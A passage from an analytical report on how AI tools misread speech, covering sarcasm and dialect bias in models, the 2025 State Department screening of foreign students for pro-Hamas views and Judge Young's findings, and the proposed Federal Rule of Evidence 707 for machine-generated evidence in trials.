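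The Mandarin figures also show how context can mislead. When the model had the earlier dialogue, it still scored 0.673 with the words blurred and the prosody flattened, nearly as high as its score from the words alone. The sentence being judged was barely intelligible, so the model must have relied largely on the earlier dialogue. This resembles priming in human listeners. It is useful to know that a conversation is full of sarcasm, but a system that judges an unclear sentence by its surroundings could also mistake a harmless remark for a threat because the callers had been arguing.

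Tests that reuse the same conversations or speakers can also overstate how much the voice helps a model detect sarcasm. In Mandarin, the original voice seemed to give Qwen3-Omni an advantage of 0.046 over the flattened one, but this shrank to 0.006 when Sun and colleagues compared only clips from the same conversation. The model had apparently been distinguishing sarcastic conversations from sincere ones, rather than individual sentences. In English, most of the advantage remained in a similar comparison within each speaker.

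As in *Words Like Knives*, more information helps only if the model gives it the right weight.

Human raters also judge some comments differently when they see the surrounding conversation. In *Toxicity Detection: Does Context Really Matter?* (2020), John Pavlopoulos and colleagues had people label the toxicity of online comments with and without that context. In one experiment, about 5 percent of the comments received the opposite label when annotators lacked context. Missing context made some comments look worse and others better. The researchers found no evidence that context improved classifiers, though those classifiers were much weaker than current language models.

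The five percent figure covers all comments, most of which are easy to understand on their own. Comments that depend on context are likely to be more common among flagged messages, since a joke about killing can look like a threat to a reader who misses the joke.

### Where newer models have improved

More capable models make some of these errors less often. They understand AAE better than their predecessors, show much less bias when a prompt names a race, and can recognise hostility behind polite words. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, so the strongest models of late 2026 may well raise fewer false alarms over sarcasm. Assuming that they have lost the dialect bias would be riskier, because Hofmann and colleagues found that it grew as models became larger. None of the experiments described here tested the models that the leading companies released in the second half of 2026.

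The larger gap is that few tests use real threats. A useful test would give the model harmless and threatening messages in several dialects, record what each writer meant, and vary how much of the conversation the model received. To tell a false-alarm rate of 1 percent from one of 2 percent under the usual statistical conventions, researchers would need about 2,300 harmless messages in each dialect, over a hundred times as many as Törnberg used.

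School threat assessment teams could supply some of the test material. Teams that follow Cornell's guidelines record a student's words and explanation, and Florida's records show whether an attack followed. Researchers could use these files, with names removed, to test whether software separates serious threats from jokes as well as the teams do. They could not use them to measure false alarms in everyday speech, because the files contain only remarks that someone thought worth reporting.

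## Social media screening of foreign students for political views

Most of the software described so far is used to detect threats and crimes. In 2025 US officials began looking for a political allegiance, support for Hamas, among foreign students and academics. The United States designates Hamas, the Palestinian group that led the October 7, 2023 attack on Israel, as a terrorist organisation. Many foreign citizens had joined the campus protests against Israel's war in Gaza.

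In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders, under a programme called "Catch and Revoke", and cancel the visas of people who appeared to support Hamas. That month the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association (MESA) sued Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other officials. The trial in July revealed how the government had chosen the people it arrested.

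### From an opinion to "support"

Free-speech law does not protect a true threat, so officials who correctly identify one can act on the words alone. But "support for Hamas" can mean several things, which the law treats differently. Giving the group money or services is the crime of material support. Praising it is lawful for a citizen, unless the words are likely to cause imminent violence. A student can also accuse Israel of genocide, or march beside someone handing out Hamas flyers, without sympathizing with Hamas.

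To decide whether a post shows "support", a reader has to judge what the words say about Israel, whether the writer also favours Hamas, and whether favouring Hamas counts as support. Officials cited one student's use of the slogan "From the river to the sea, Palestine will be free", which some people hear as a call to destroy Israel and others as a call for Palestinian freedom. Police who suspect a planned attack may later find a weapon that confirms their suspicion, but there is rarely such evidence to confirm a suspected opinion.

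### What software did and what people did

The claim that AI chose the targets rests on press reports and the plaintiffs' allegations. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression (2025), which summarises court rulings on speech, reports that the plaintiffs argued the programme used AI to flag speech critical of Israel. The trial, in which Judge William Young heard 15 witnesses over nine days, did not establish this. In *Findings of Fact and Rulings of Law*, Young (2025) traced five cases from the analysts' reports to the decisions to deport. He described people making the judgments at every stage and did not mention AI in his findings of fact.

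The programme's name comes from a cable that Rubio sent to more than 200 diplomatic posts on February 28, 2025. It told consular officers to monitor visa holders through the government's law enforcement systems and generally to revoke the visa of anyone they caught misusing it. The cable's full title mentions "visa systems messages", presumably alerts that a database sends when, for example, police arrest a visa holder, which software can do by matching names to arrest records without interpreting speech.

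A second cable, on March 25, told officers to screen the social media of visa applicants and visa holders. A third, in May, reported that revocations had at least doubled from the same weeks of 2024. That increase doesn't show how many people lost visas over their views, since the government also revokes visas for crimes such as drunk driving.

The protesters' names came instead from websites and senior officials. In early March, leaders of the Department of Homeland Security told Peter Hatch, who ran the intelligence office of its investigative branch, to review the people listed on Canary Mission, a website with anonymous authors that profiles people it accuses of promoting hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews. The site listed more than 5,000 people. Hatch had not known it existed. He also received names from senior officials and took some from the website of Betar US, a Zionist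 group.

To get through the list quickly, Hatch moved analysts from counterterrorism and other units into a "tiger team". Analysts normally wrote a report on everyone they reviewed, but this list was so long that they wrote reports only on people who had taken part in protests, fewer than 5 percent of the names. They were selecting people for protesting, regardless of their views on Hamas.

Nobody gave the analysts a definition of "supporting terrorist organizations". Hatch testified that they looked for indicators, from statements supporting a terrorist leader to donations, and left it to others to judge whether someone supported terrorism. Homeland Security's National Security Division then chose which reports to send to the State Department with a referral letter. John Armstrong, the State Department's senior consular official, relied solely on the reports and letters when he advised Rubio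 to deport Mahmoud Khalil, a protest leader at Columbia University. In another case, Rubio wrote that he deferred to Homeland Security's assessment.

Young called the process "essentially frictionless" and found that officials approved almost every name analysts sent them. Canary Mission's list did what a classifier does in other systems, and human review added little to it. In at least one case, the website's own article was a significant source of corroboration for its allegations.

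The trial doesn't rule out that the government used AI, perhaps to find some of the people whose files the court never saw. Rubio said in late March that his department had revoked 300 or more visas, and the court examined only five people's files closely. Officials claimed privilege over their discussions with the White House, and Hatch declined to say more about the indicators.

### Khalil and Öztürk

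In all five cases State Department staff recorded weaknesses in the evidence before Rubio or Armstrong made the decision.

| Person | What officials cited | What State Department staff noted |
|---|---|---|
| Yunseo Chung | Charges including trespass after a protest at Barnard College, where others gave out Hamas flyers | No other ground for deporting her, such as material support for terrorism |
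| Mahmoud Khalil | Leading protests and negotiating for protesters at Columbia University | No other ground for deporting him |
| Badar Khan Suri | Posts, articles and his marriage to the daughter of a senior Hamas figure | No further public information about antisemitic conduct |
| Mohsen Mahdawi | Leading protests, a slogan, a poem and the alleged intimidation of pro-Israel students | No indication of material support for terrorism |
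| Rümeysa Öztürk | A newspaper article she co-wrote and her associations | No evidence of antisemitic activity or of statements supporting terrorism |

Khalil was a permanent resident, married to a US citizen, and the analysts noted no criminal history. Their March 6, 2025 report included news articles and social media posts about his part in the protests. The referral letter linked him to a protest at Barnard where Hamas flyers had circulated, but contained no evidence that he had handed any out. On March 8 Armstrong recommended deporting him, Rubio agreed, and agents arrested him that evening in the lobby of his apartment building. Three days later the White House press secretary told reporters that Khalil had distributed pro-Hamas flyers.

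Rubio used a 1990 provision that allows the government to deport people whose presence the secretary of state believes could seriously harm foreign policy. Armstrong warned him that the State Department knew of no earlier use. In Khalil's case, the government later listed four earlier uses, all in the 1990s and none about speech in the United States.

Öztürk, a Turkish graduate student at Tufts University, co-wrote an article in 2024 that urged Tufts to disclose its investments and sell its holdings in companies with ties to Israel. The analysts attached a news story about Tufts' suspension of a different group, Students for Justice in Palestine, partly over signs that showed weapons. They could not find pictures of signs matching the description, and the story attributed nothing to Öztürk.

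Stuart Wilson, a State Department official, reviewed the referral on March 21 and wrote that Homeland Security had provided no evidence that Öztürk had made any public statement supporting a terrorist organisation. He added that Armstrong could still cancel her visa at his discretion, which Armstrong did the same day. Four days later plainclothes agents seized her on a street in Somerville, Massachusetts, and within about a day she was in a detention centre in Louisiana.

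Wilson's review had caught the false inference, but the power Armstrong used doesn't require proof of support for terrorism. Armstrong testified that he had "thought long and hard" about the case and had acted because of her protests and associations, which he did not regard as speech. Young believed him but ruled that he had misunderstood the First Amendment, which protects expressive actions as well as words.

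### The government's position

The government denied that it had a policy of deporting people for their opinions. According to Law360, its lawyer told the court that the visa revocations were a response to threats to national security. Rubio argued publicly that nobody has a right to a visa, and that officials should be able to revoke one if they learn something that would have led them to refuse it. He said he was acting against people who took over buildings, vandalised campuses and harassed Jewish students. Armstrong warned the court that mistakenly overlooking a threat could lead to an attack like the Boston Marathon bombing.

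The government's lawyers also relied on *Harisiades v. Shaughnessy*, a 1952 Supreme Court ruling that allowed the deportation of former Communist Party members, and on later cases that give the government wide freedom to decide whom to admit. Young acknowledged that the legal question was complex and that the Supreme Court had never expressly overruled *Harisiades*.

The argument from conduct is reasonable where there was misconduct. A government can deport a visitor for serious crimes without asking about his politics, and police had charged Chung with trespass. But the argument doesn't explain Öztürk's case, in which officials cited an article and some associations against her. A reporter asked Rubio whether she had done any of the things he was describing. He said she met his standard of people who support movements that "run counter to the foreign policy of the United States", a standard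 someone can meet just by holding an opinion.

The administration's lawyers also made two defences that fit together awkwardly. Reason's *The Trump Administration Says Its Speech-Based Deportation Policy 'Does Not Exist'* points out that they denied the policy existed while arguing that it was constitutional.

### What the courts have decided

Young ruled on September 30, 2025 that Rubio and Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, had violated the First Amendment. He accepted part of the government's denial, finding that they had never meant to deport every pro-Palestinian foreigner, but concluded that they had set out to make examples of a few so that others would fall silent. He held that foreign citizens lawfully in the country have the same free-speech rights as Americans. He distinguished *Harisiades* because Congress had specifically found that the Communist Party advocated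 violent revolution, and had made no such finding about the people in this case.

Knight First Amendment Institute's *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*, the case page of a group whose lawyers represent the plaintiffs, describes Young's later order. On January 22, 2026, he declared the policy unconstitutional and set it aside under the law that governs federal agencies, but he did not grant the full injunction the plaintiffs wanted. He gave extra protection to people who had been members of the AAUP or MESA during the case. If one of them went to court over a harmful change in immigration status, the judge would presume the change was retaliation for protected speech unless the government proved otherwise by clear and convincing evidence.

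Both sides appealed, and the Knight First Amendment Institute reports that the appeals court has suspended the special protection for members. The rest of the order appears to remain in force. The government filed its last listed brief on October 29, 2026, and by late November the court had not scheduled oral argument. The AAUP (2026) argues in its brief that immigration law does not bar the district court from hearing the case. If the appeals court disagrees, it could end the suit without deciding whether the policy is constitutional.

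Young's ruling doesn't settle Khalil's case. In *Petitioner's Opening Brief* (2026), the Center for Constitutional Rights asks a different appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, to review an order against him from the Board of Immigration Appeals.

A second judge, in California, has reached a similar conclusion in a case that Stanford University's student newspaper, the Stanford Daily, brought with two foreign former students. Spitalniak (2026), in *Judge rules Trump policies deporting foreign students based on speech unconstitutional*, quotes Judge Noël Wise's statement that freedom of speech "belongs to the people". Rulings by trial judges do not bind other courts, so another judge could disagree with both.

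In a third suit, filed in New York in October 2025, the United Auto Workers, the Communications Workers of America and the American Federation of Teachers challenge the monitoring itself. The unions, represented by lawyers from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, allege that the government uses AI and other automated tools to search foreigners' social media for views it dislikes. This suit is more likely than the AAUP's to reveal what the software does, because the AAUP's case concerned arrests and deportations.

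### Evidence of self-censorship

Nadje Al-Ali, a professor at Brown University and a permanent resident, told Young's court that after Khalil's arrest she cancelled trips abroad, stopped attending protests and dropped an article about Hamas and Israel. Megan Hyska, a Canadian philosopher at Northwestern University, drafted an opinion article critical of the Trump administration in response to Öztürk's arrest, but decided it was not safe to publish. Bernhard Nickel, a German philosopher at Harvard, stopped signing public letters and cancelled a visit to his terminally ill brother.

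The AAUP's general counsel said that some foreign members had stopped coming to meetings or attended with their cameras off. MESA presented evidence that it had received meaningfully fewer submissions for its annual meeting.

The government called these fears self-imposed, and its lawyer quoted the philosopher Kierkegaard: "anxiety is the dizziness of freedom." Young answered that it was an odd kind of freedom that kept people from visiting relatives and publishing their writing. All three professors belonged to an organisation that was suing, so they had a stake in the result, but they described specific things they had given up, and Young found them credible.

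Their testimony can't show how common self-censorship was, and it probably misses the people who were most afraid. Young refused to let witnesses testify anonymously, so a student who feared deportation for an article had good reason not to criticise the government in court. No student visa holder testified for the plaintiffs. The organisations' records are also limited evidence, because people may have stayed away from MESA's meeting for reasons unrelated to the arrests.

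### Why better accuracy would not settle the case

More careful reading could have prevented the girl's arrest over her chat at Fairview Middle School, but it would not solve two problems with Catch and Revoke.

Testing can't establish how accurate screening software is until people agree on which posts it should flag. Suppose software flags 1,000 posts by foreign students, of which 50 praise Hamas and 950 criticise Israel without mentioning Hamas. An official who treats criticism of Israel as support for Hamas would say that every flag was correct, while an official who counts only praise for Hamas would say that 5 percent were.

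Armstrong testified that he had received no guidance on what antisemitism is, and that antisemites sometimes claim to oppose only Israel, which he called "a dodge". His own department's website says that criticism of Israel similar to criticism of any other country is not antisemitic.

Even if everyone accepts the narrow definition and the software finds the 50 posts that praise Hamas without error, the writers are still protected, if Young is right, unless their words were likely to cause imminent violence. The government could not lawfully punish anyone based on a correct flag alone. With true threats, by contrast, greater accuracy helps the police find speech that the law lets them act on.

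A perfect detector could also silence more people. A student may now risk posting an opinion, hoping no official will see it, but she would lose that hope if she knew the software missed nothing.

Accuracy would become more important if the appeals court overturned Young's ruling and allowed the government to deport people for expressing support for Hamas. The definition of support and the rate of false positives would then help determine who was deported.

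Accuracy already matters for people applying from abroad. Young's ruling concerns foreign citizens who are lawfully in the United States, and courts give the government much more freedom to turn away people who have never entered. The Knight First Amendment Institute's list of trial exhibits includes a June 18, 2025 cable on expanding the vetting of student and exchange visa applicants. Rubio has said that some people never learn why the government refused them a visa. If the software mistranslated an applicant's post or classified a joke as serious, the applicant might therefore never get to explain.

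## Machine output under the rules of evidence

A defendant in a criminal trial has more protection than a visa applicant, because a judge decides what the jury may hear and the prosecutor must justify each exhibit. A prosecutor with a recorded jail call could offer the recording, a transcript, or a machine's conclusion about what the caller meant. The Federal Rules of Evidence, which govern federal trials and are a model for many states, treat the three differently.

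### The recording, the transcript and the conclusion

Recordings are the easiest machine output to admit. The hearsay rule does not keep out a defendant's own words when the prosecution offers them against him. Under Rule 901, the prosecutor needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the recording genuine, which can come from someone who knows the caller's voice.

Convincing fakes challenge that low standard. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal case in Texas in which an informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that led to another person's indictment. Prosecutors later dropped the case, and a court sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that AI made the material. Claims that an exhibit is a deepfake still seem rare in federal courts, since only 15 of the 931 judges who answered a survey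 had dealt with one. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, a group of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal rules, has a working draft that would raise the standard when a party produces actual evidence that AI fabricated an exhibit. The other side would then have to convince the judge that the exhibit was more likely than not authentic.

When a recording is in English, federal courts usually treat the transcript as a listening aid and tell jurors that the recording is the evidence. When it is in another language, the English translation usually becomes evidence itself, because jurors can't check it by listening, and the translator testifies as an expert. If software wrote the transcript, a prosecutor can ask someone who has listened to the recording to testify that the transcript is accurate. If the recording is unclear, the transcript may have influenced what that witness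 heard.

A machine's conclusion about meaning most resembles an expert's opinion, which Rule 702 governs. The party offering an expert must show the judge that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. The test grew out of *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which the Supreme Court told trial judges to consider factors such as whether a method had been tested and how often it was wrong. The judiciary added the "more likely than not" standard to the rule in 2023. Many courts had been leaving reliability for jurors to weigh, according to Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee, in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026).

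Rule 704(b), which bears directly on software that infers intent, also forbids an expert in a criminal trial to give an opinion on whether the defendant had the mental state that the crime requires. The Supreme Court read this ban narrowly in *Diaz v. United States* (2024). It allowed an agent to testify that most drug couriers know what they are carrying, because he had not said that the defendant knew. An expert could therefore tell jurors how people in a gang use a phrase, but not that a defendant who used it on a call intended a murder.

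### Officers who explain coded talk

Federal courts have long let experienced officers explain drug slang to juries. An officer who has heard hundreds of dealers say "window" for methamphetamine knows a meaning that most jurors don't, and Rule 702 allows a witness to qualify as an expert through experience.

Courts have objected when the officer goes beyond established slang. In *United States v. Hermanek* (2002), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that prosecutors had not shown how an agent worked out the meaning of words that were new to him. In *United States v. Dukagjini* (2003), the Second Circuit criticised an agent for going beyond drug terms and telling the jury what conversations meant in general, though it upheld the convictions.

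Prosecutors sometimes present the officer as an ordinary witness instead. Rule 701 lets ordinary witnesses give opinions that are based on what they perceived and need no specialised knowledge. In *United States v. Hampton* (2013), the appeals court in Washington, D.C., reversed a conviction after an FBI agent had interpreted recorded calls as an ordinary witness. Jurors could not tell whether his interpretations came from the calls they had heard or from other parts of the investigation.

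Software that proposes meanings for new slang does the part of the job that the court in Hermanek found hardest to justify. If an expert testifies that he relied on such a program, the judge can examine that reliance under Rule 702. But an officer who reads a program's suggestion, listens to the call and comes to agree may sincerely describe the interpretation as his own. The defence would need to know about the suggestion to challenge it.

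### The case against 911 call analysis

A method for judging emergency calls shows how an untested interpretation of speech can influence a prosecution. Tracy Harpster, a retired deputy police chief from Ohio, taught police and prosecutors that they could find signs in a 911 call that the caller had committed the reported killing. The signs, which included giving irrelevant details and failing to plead urgently for help, came from a study of 100 calls, half from guilty callers and half from innocent ones.

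Searching 100 calls for differences between two groups is a reasonable way to find ideas worth testing. But researchers will find some differences by chance, and they need new calls to learn which are real. People who have just found a body also react in very different ways.

In December 2022 ProPublica reported that it had found more than 100 cases in 26 states in which police or prosecutors had used Harpster's methods. Researchers who later tried to confirm his claims, including experts at the FBI, had largely failed. ProPublica also published a message to Harpster from a Missouri prosecutor who knew that her state's courts did not recognise the method as a science. She wrote that she had presented its ideas to the jury in a murder trial without calling them science, which avoided a hearing on whether the method worked. The defendant, who was convicted of killing his wife, won a new trial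 and was acquitted.

Harpster's method needed no software, but a prosecutor could introduce a program's output the same way, by having a witness describe it without calling it expert opinion. The judge might then never examine the program's error rate.

### The gap that Rule 707 would fill

Rule 702 governs what witnesses say, so it applies to a program's output when an expert relies on it in testimony. It is unclear whether the rule applies when the output reaches the jury without an expert. A party can offer the output directly, with a certificate under Rule 902(13) that it came from a properly working electronic process. An ordinary witness can also present it, such as, in Furman's example, a person who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program but has no idea how it works. The hearsay rule is unlikely to help the defendant, because it exists to protect cross-examination and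 nobody can cross-examine a program.

The judiciary published proposed Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. That version would extend Rule 702's reliability requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if the same conclusion from a human witness would have to meet them. It would exempt the output of "simple scientific instruments", so a party would not have to prove that a thermometer is reliable.

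In May 2026 the committee revised the draft to cover "artificial intelligence", defined as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. The definition's wording comes from a 2020 statute. The revised text sets out the four requirements of Rule 702 in full. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, though in "exceptional circumstances" a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. That party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

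The draft no longer exempts simple instruments. Instead, it exempts facts subject to judicial notice, which a court may accept without proof because nobody could reasonably dispute them. Courts already take judicial notice of distances from Google Maps. A judge could not do the same for the meaning of a sarcastic remark on a jail call, so the exemption would not cover a program's interpretation of intent.

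The rule's effect on transcripts is less obvious because it covers only output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. Courts usually require an expert for a translation from Arabic, so a machine translation offered on its own would probably need to pass the rule's test. Transcribing a clear English recording does not usually take an expert, so a machine transcript of it might not need to pass the test.

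### The objections and the replies

The committee received 59 written comments by the deadline of February 16, 2026. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with revisions and 27 opposed it. More arrived late, since the total in the agenda for the May meeting is over 70 (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026).

Many opponents thought the rule unnecessary. The Justice Department wrote that it was "likely to create problems where few problems currently exist" (Law360, *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*). It argued that existing rules already cover AI evidence and that judges can demand an expert when they need one. The American Bar Association also considers the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). In testimony included in a U.S. Courts hearing packet (2026), one witness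 reported searching the case law and finding no example of a party trying to offer generative AI's conclusions without an expert.

The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that it was already happening, especially in criminal cases. Nicole Owens, the federal public defender for Idaho, told the committee that defenders were seeing such evidence. She distinguished a program that copies a phone's contents, which may need no expert, from an AI tool that searches the copy for patterns and infers who is connected to whom. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, said that under current law a judge could admit such a conclusion through an ordinary witness with no reliability check.

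The failed search for cases is limited evidence because it covered only generative AI, and many programs that classify speech are not generative. Reported opinions also record mainly disputes that lawyers raised, so if a defence lawyer doesn't object to a printout, there may be no opinion to find. Owens's account is limited too, because she is an advocate for defendants and the minutes don't record how many cases she had in mind.

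Other critics thought the rule might let in more bad evidence. *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), by the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF), a group that litigates and lobbies on legal policy, argues that the text would "open the door to more unreliable testimony", despite its laudable aim. The worry is that a party could follow the rule to present software without a person whom the other side can question. Some commenters wanted to require an expert every time. The committee's reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, prepared one draft that required an expert to establish reliability, another that also required one at trial, and the middle version that members preferred.

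The middle version depends on judges finding "exceptional circumstances" only rarely. The committee's explanatory note helps by stating that a party will "ordinarily" be unable to meet the standards without an expert. It also recommends that judges consider warning jurors that machine output can be wrong. But the jury would still hear a conclusion from a machine that no one can question about its reasons.

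A third dispute was over definitions. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad because it might include faxes and emails, and critics found the exemption for simple instruments vague. Changing the term to "artificial intelligence" only partly resolves the first complaint. The Justice Department objects that its own definition differs from the statute's, and that many technologies in daily court use combine AI with other software. A keyword list for jail calls is hard to classify because it only matches words, but its flag could count as a recommendation about which call to investigate.

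Some commenters wanted a test for AI evidence separate from Rule 702. Capra answered that experts present much of this evidence, so the same output could face both tests. That is a persuasive reason to use the same standard, but a separate AI test could have listed the questions that matter most for software, which the draft leaves to the explanatory note.

The American College of Trial Lawyers was among the supporters of proposed FRE 707, arguing that AI output often works like expert testimony and should meet the same standard (*Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*). Grimm and Grossman (2026) wrote to the committee because so many comments had been negative, and argued that the new rule would help with problems that people doubted the current rules could adequately address.

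### What happened to the proposal

On May 7, 2026, the committee unanimously chose to study the revised draft further. The changes were large enough to need another round of public comment, but members first wanted to hear from technical experts and practising lawyers. Furman reported this to the Standing Committee, which oversees the federal rules committees, for its June meeting.

The committee scheduled a conference for the autumn. One purpose was to decide whether the rules on AI output and deepfakes were needed, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a paper from Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ). Brinsa reports that the committee met in Boston on October 15 and opened with a panel on deepfakes.

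Rule 707 could not have taken effect soon even with strong support in Boston. The revised draft would have to be republished and then approved by the Standing Committee, the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, and Congress could still block it. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project, so the draft may never become a rule.

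### A jail call as an exhibit

Imagine that a man in jail awaiting trial for robbery phones his brother. The main witness against him is a neighbour called Dennis. "Don't worry about Dennis," the man says. "I'll take care of him when I get out." The jail's software produces a report that reads "plan to kill a witness, confidence 94 percent". Prosecutors charge the brothers with conspiring to murder Dennis. They call the jail investigator to present the report, though she only ran the software and doesn't know how it works.

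Before reaching the reliability test, the judge would have to decide whether a person who gave the same opinion would need to be an expert. Prosecutors might argue that Rule 707 does not apply because understanding a phone call is something everyone does. That argument would undermine the reason for offering the report, since jurors could then listen to the call and judge it for themselves, and the report would add only the appearance of scientific authority. If the call does need specialised interpretation, the report must pass the reliability test.

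The prosecutor would then have to show that the report rested on sufficient data. That would depend partly on whether the model received the whole call or only one sentence, and whether it had the brothers' earlier calls, in which "take care of" might have meant paying Dennis the money they owed him. It would also depend on whether the transcript was right or the speaker had said "I'll take care of *it*." Under the committee's note, judges should also consider whether the training data represent the people involved. If the brothers speak African American English and the training calls came mostly from speakers of mainstream English, the prosecutor would need test results for speakers of African American English.

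To show that the method is reliable, the prosecutor would need tests on calls similar to this one, preferably run by someone other than the developer. The model's 94 percent score for this call would not be enough, because the court can't know how often calls with that score turned out to involve a plan unless someone has checked.

The value of any test would also depend on which calls it used and how they were labeled. Suppose the developer tried the software on 1,000 calls, half of them about real plans to kill, and it caught 90 percent of the plans and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the other calls. About 95 percent of its flags would be right. But if only one in 10,000 ordinary jail calls concerned such a plan, fewer than one flag in 500 would be right with the same error rates. The prosecutor would also have to explain how the testers knew which calls contained real plans. If they relied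 on investigators' opinions, the test measured how often the software agreed with investigators.

Finally, the prosecutor would have to show that the software had worked reliably on this particular call. The note warns judges about "function creep", the use of a system for purposes its makers did not intend. A program built to help investigators choose which calls to play may have the wrong settings for a murder trial. The jail would need records of which version it ran, and an expert should be able to run the call again and get the same result.

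The defence could attack the report even if the judge admitted it. The note suggests that an opponent could expose inconsistencies in a program's output, much as a lawyer confronts a witness with an earlier statement. A defence expert with access to the software might rerun it with the preceding minute of conversation included and show that the label changes from "plan to kill" to "dispute over money". The note therefore says judges should consider whether the opponent and independent evaluators can access the system. Vendors may resist giving that access on grounds of trade secrecy.

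A prosecutor could not meet these requirements using only what LEO Technologies and Securus have published about their prison systems, because neither company gives a rate of false alarms or misses. An expert from either company could describe its system's design and training, but would still need test results.

The report would also raise the problem behind Rule 704(b), because the words "plan to kill" describe the mental state that the prosecution has to prove. A human expert could not have given that opinion, but the ban applies to "an expert witness", and draft Rule 707 imports only the requirements of Rule 702. A judge could still exclude the report as unhelpful or unfairly prejudicial, but an explicit ban would be safer, since it would be odd to admit a program's opinion on a question its designer could not address as an expert.

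The prosecutor has a better case without the report. She can play the call, ask Dennis whether the brothers owed him money, and look for evidence outside the conversation, such as a brother buying a gun the next day or searching for Dennis's new address. The software would then have served its purpose by leading investigators to the call.

### Decisions that never reach a trial judge

Most of the harm described in earlier sections happened before any trial, and the rules of evidence would not have prevented it. Under Rule 1101, those rules generally do not apply when a judge issues an arrest or search warrant, when a grand jury considers an indictment, or when a court decides on bail or a sentence. The title of the revised Rule 707 refers to evidence "presented at trial".

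To get a warrant, police must show probable cause, a much lower standard than proof at trial. A judge can ask how trustworthy an informant is and could ask the same about a program, but no federal rule of evidence requires the police to produce an error rate. In an emergency, police may not need a warrant. No trial judge had reason to examine the software that flagged the Illinois student teacher, because prosecutors filed no charges.

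Most of the remaining cases end in guilty pleas, such as Darren Zhou's over his messages to ChatGPT. About nine in ten federal defendants plead guilty, and the threat of a damaging exhibit can influence that decision even if a judge would have excluded the exhibit.

Schools can suspend a student without applying the rules of evidence. Prisons need only "some evidence" to take away time earned for good behaviour, under the Supreme Court's decision in *Superintendent v. Hill* (1985). Consular officers refuse visas without holding trials, and immigration judges are not bound by the federal rules of evidence. Better protection in each setting would have to come from the laws and policies that govern it.

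### The European approach

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates some systems before anyone uses them. Its list of high-risk uses includes tools that help police or prosecutors evaluate the reliability of evidence during a criminal investigation, and tools that help officials examine visa applications. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable training data, keep technical records and design for human oversight. The Act does not determine whether a court may admit a system's output, which is mostly a matter for national law.

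It is unclear whether software that interprets a suspect's call counts as evaluating the reliability of evidence. A program that checks whether a recording is genuine clearly does, but one that identifies a plan to kill is interpreting what the evidence means. That program might still be high-risk under another entry, which covers tools that assess a person's risk of offending.

Under the Act's original timetable, these duties were to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for listed uses like these until December 2, 2027, at the latest.

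The rules for schools are stricter and took effect earlier. Since February 2, 2025, the Act has banned AI that infers emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. Its definition of emotion recognition includes inferring a person's intentions, but only from biometric data such as the sound of a voice. A microphone that detects aggression from tone, like the one ProPublica tested in 2019, could be illegal in a European school unless the safety exception applied. Software that scans students' typed messages for threats would not be covered by the ban because text is not biometric data, though it can misjudge a joke just as badly.

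The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a European army built a model like Unit 8200's to interpret intercepted calls, the Act would not require the army to test the model on the dialects spoken in those calls.

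## What reliability to require before an interpretation counts as evidence

A judge applying Rule 702 must decide whether a method is reliable, but neither that rule nor draft Rule 707 sets a maximum error rate. Lawyers also disagree about whether a program's interpretation of speech should reach a jury. Some would use software only to find leads, some would rely on human review, some would let jurors judge the output, and some would admit it after proper tests.

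### Using software only for leads

In comments that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules summarised for its May 2026 meeting, the lawyers Jonathan, Benjamin and Timothy Redgrave proposed one of the strictest rules. Their rule would bar AI output from serving as expert testimony, though a human expert could rely on a program after showing that it is reliable for the task. Software that monitors jail calls could then lead an investigator to a call, but a prosecutor could not offer its label "plan to kill a witness" as expert testimony.

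The argument for a ban is especially strong when the opinion concerns intent. Jurors can hear the call themselves, so they lose little without the machine's label, and Rule 704(b) already bars human experts from telling them what a defendant had in mind.

Roth's *Machine Testimony* (2017) argues against a broad ban on risky machine evidence. Courts turned to machines largely because human witnesses are fallible, so a ban could leave jurors with worse evidence, such as the testimony of a detective who has already decided that "window" means methamphetamine. Roth also told the committee that the Redgraves' draft would let in AI output as "ordinary fact evidence", an exception that could defeat the rule's purpose.

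A ban limited to opinions about intent would answer much of this, because it would leave breath tests and DNA software alone and could cover the detective's opinion too. It would also have to cover ordinary witnesses, the gap that Rule 707 would fill. According to Solum's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, instead proposes a solution based on hearsay law. Roth doubts that the hearsay rule would be easy to adapt. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that a map pin placed by Google Earth was not hearsay, although it would have been if a person had placed it.

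Barring machine interpretations from trial would not have helped the girl at Fairview, who spent a night in custody because of an investigative lead. Software that only produces leads still needs a standard for what officials may do with them.

### Relying on human review

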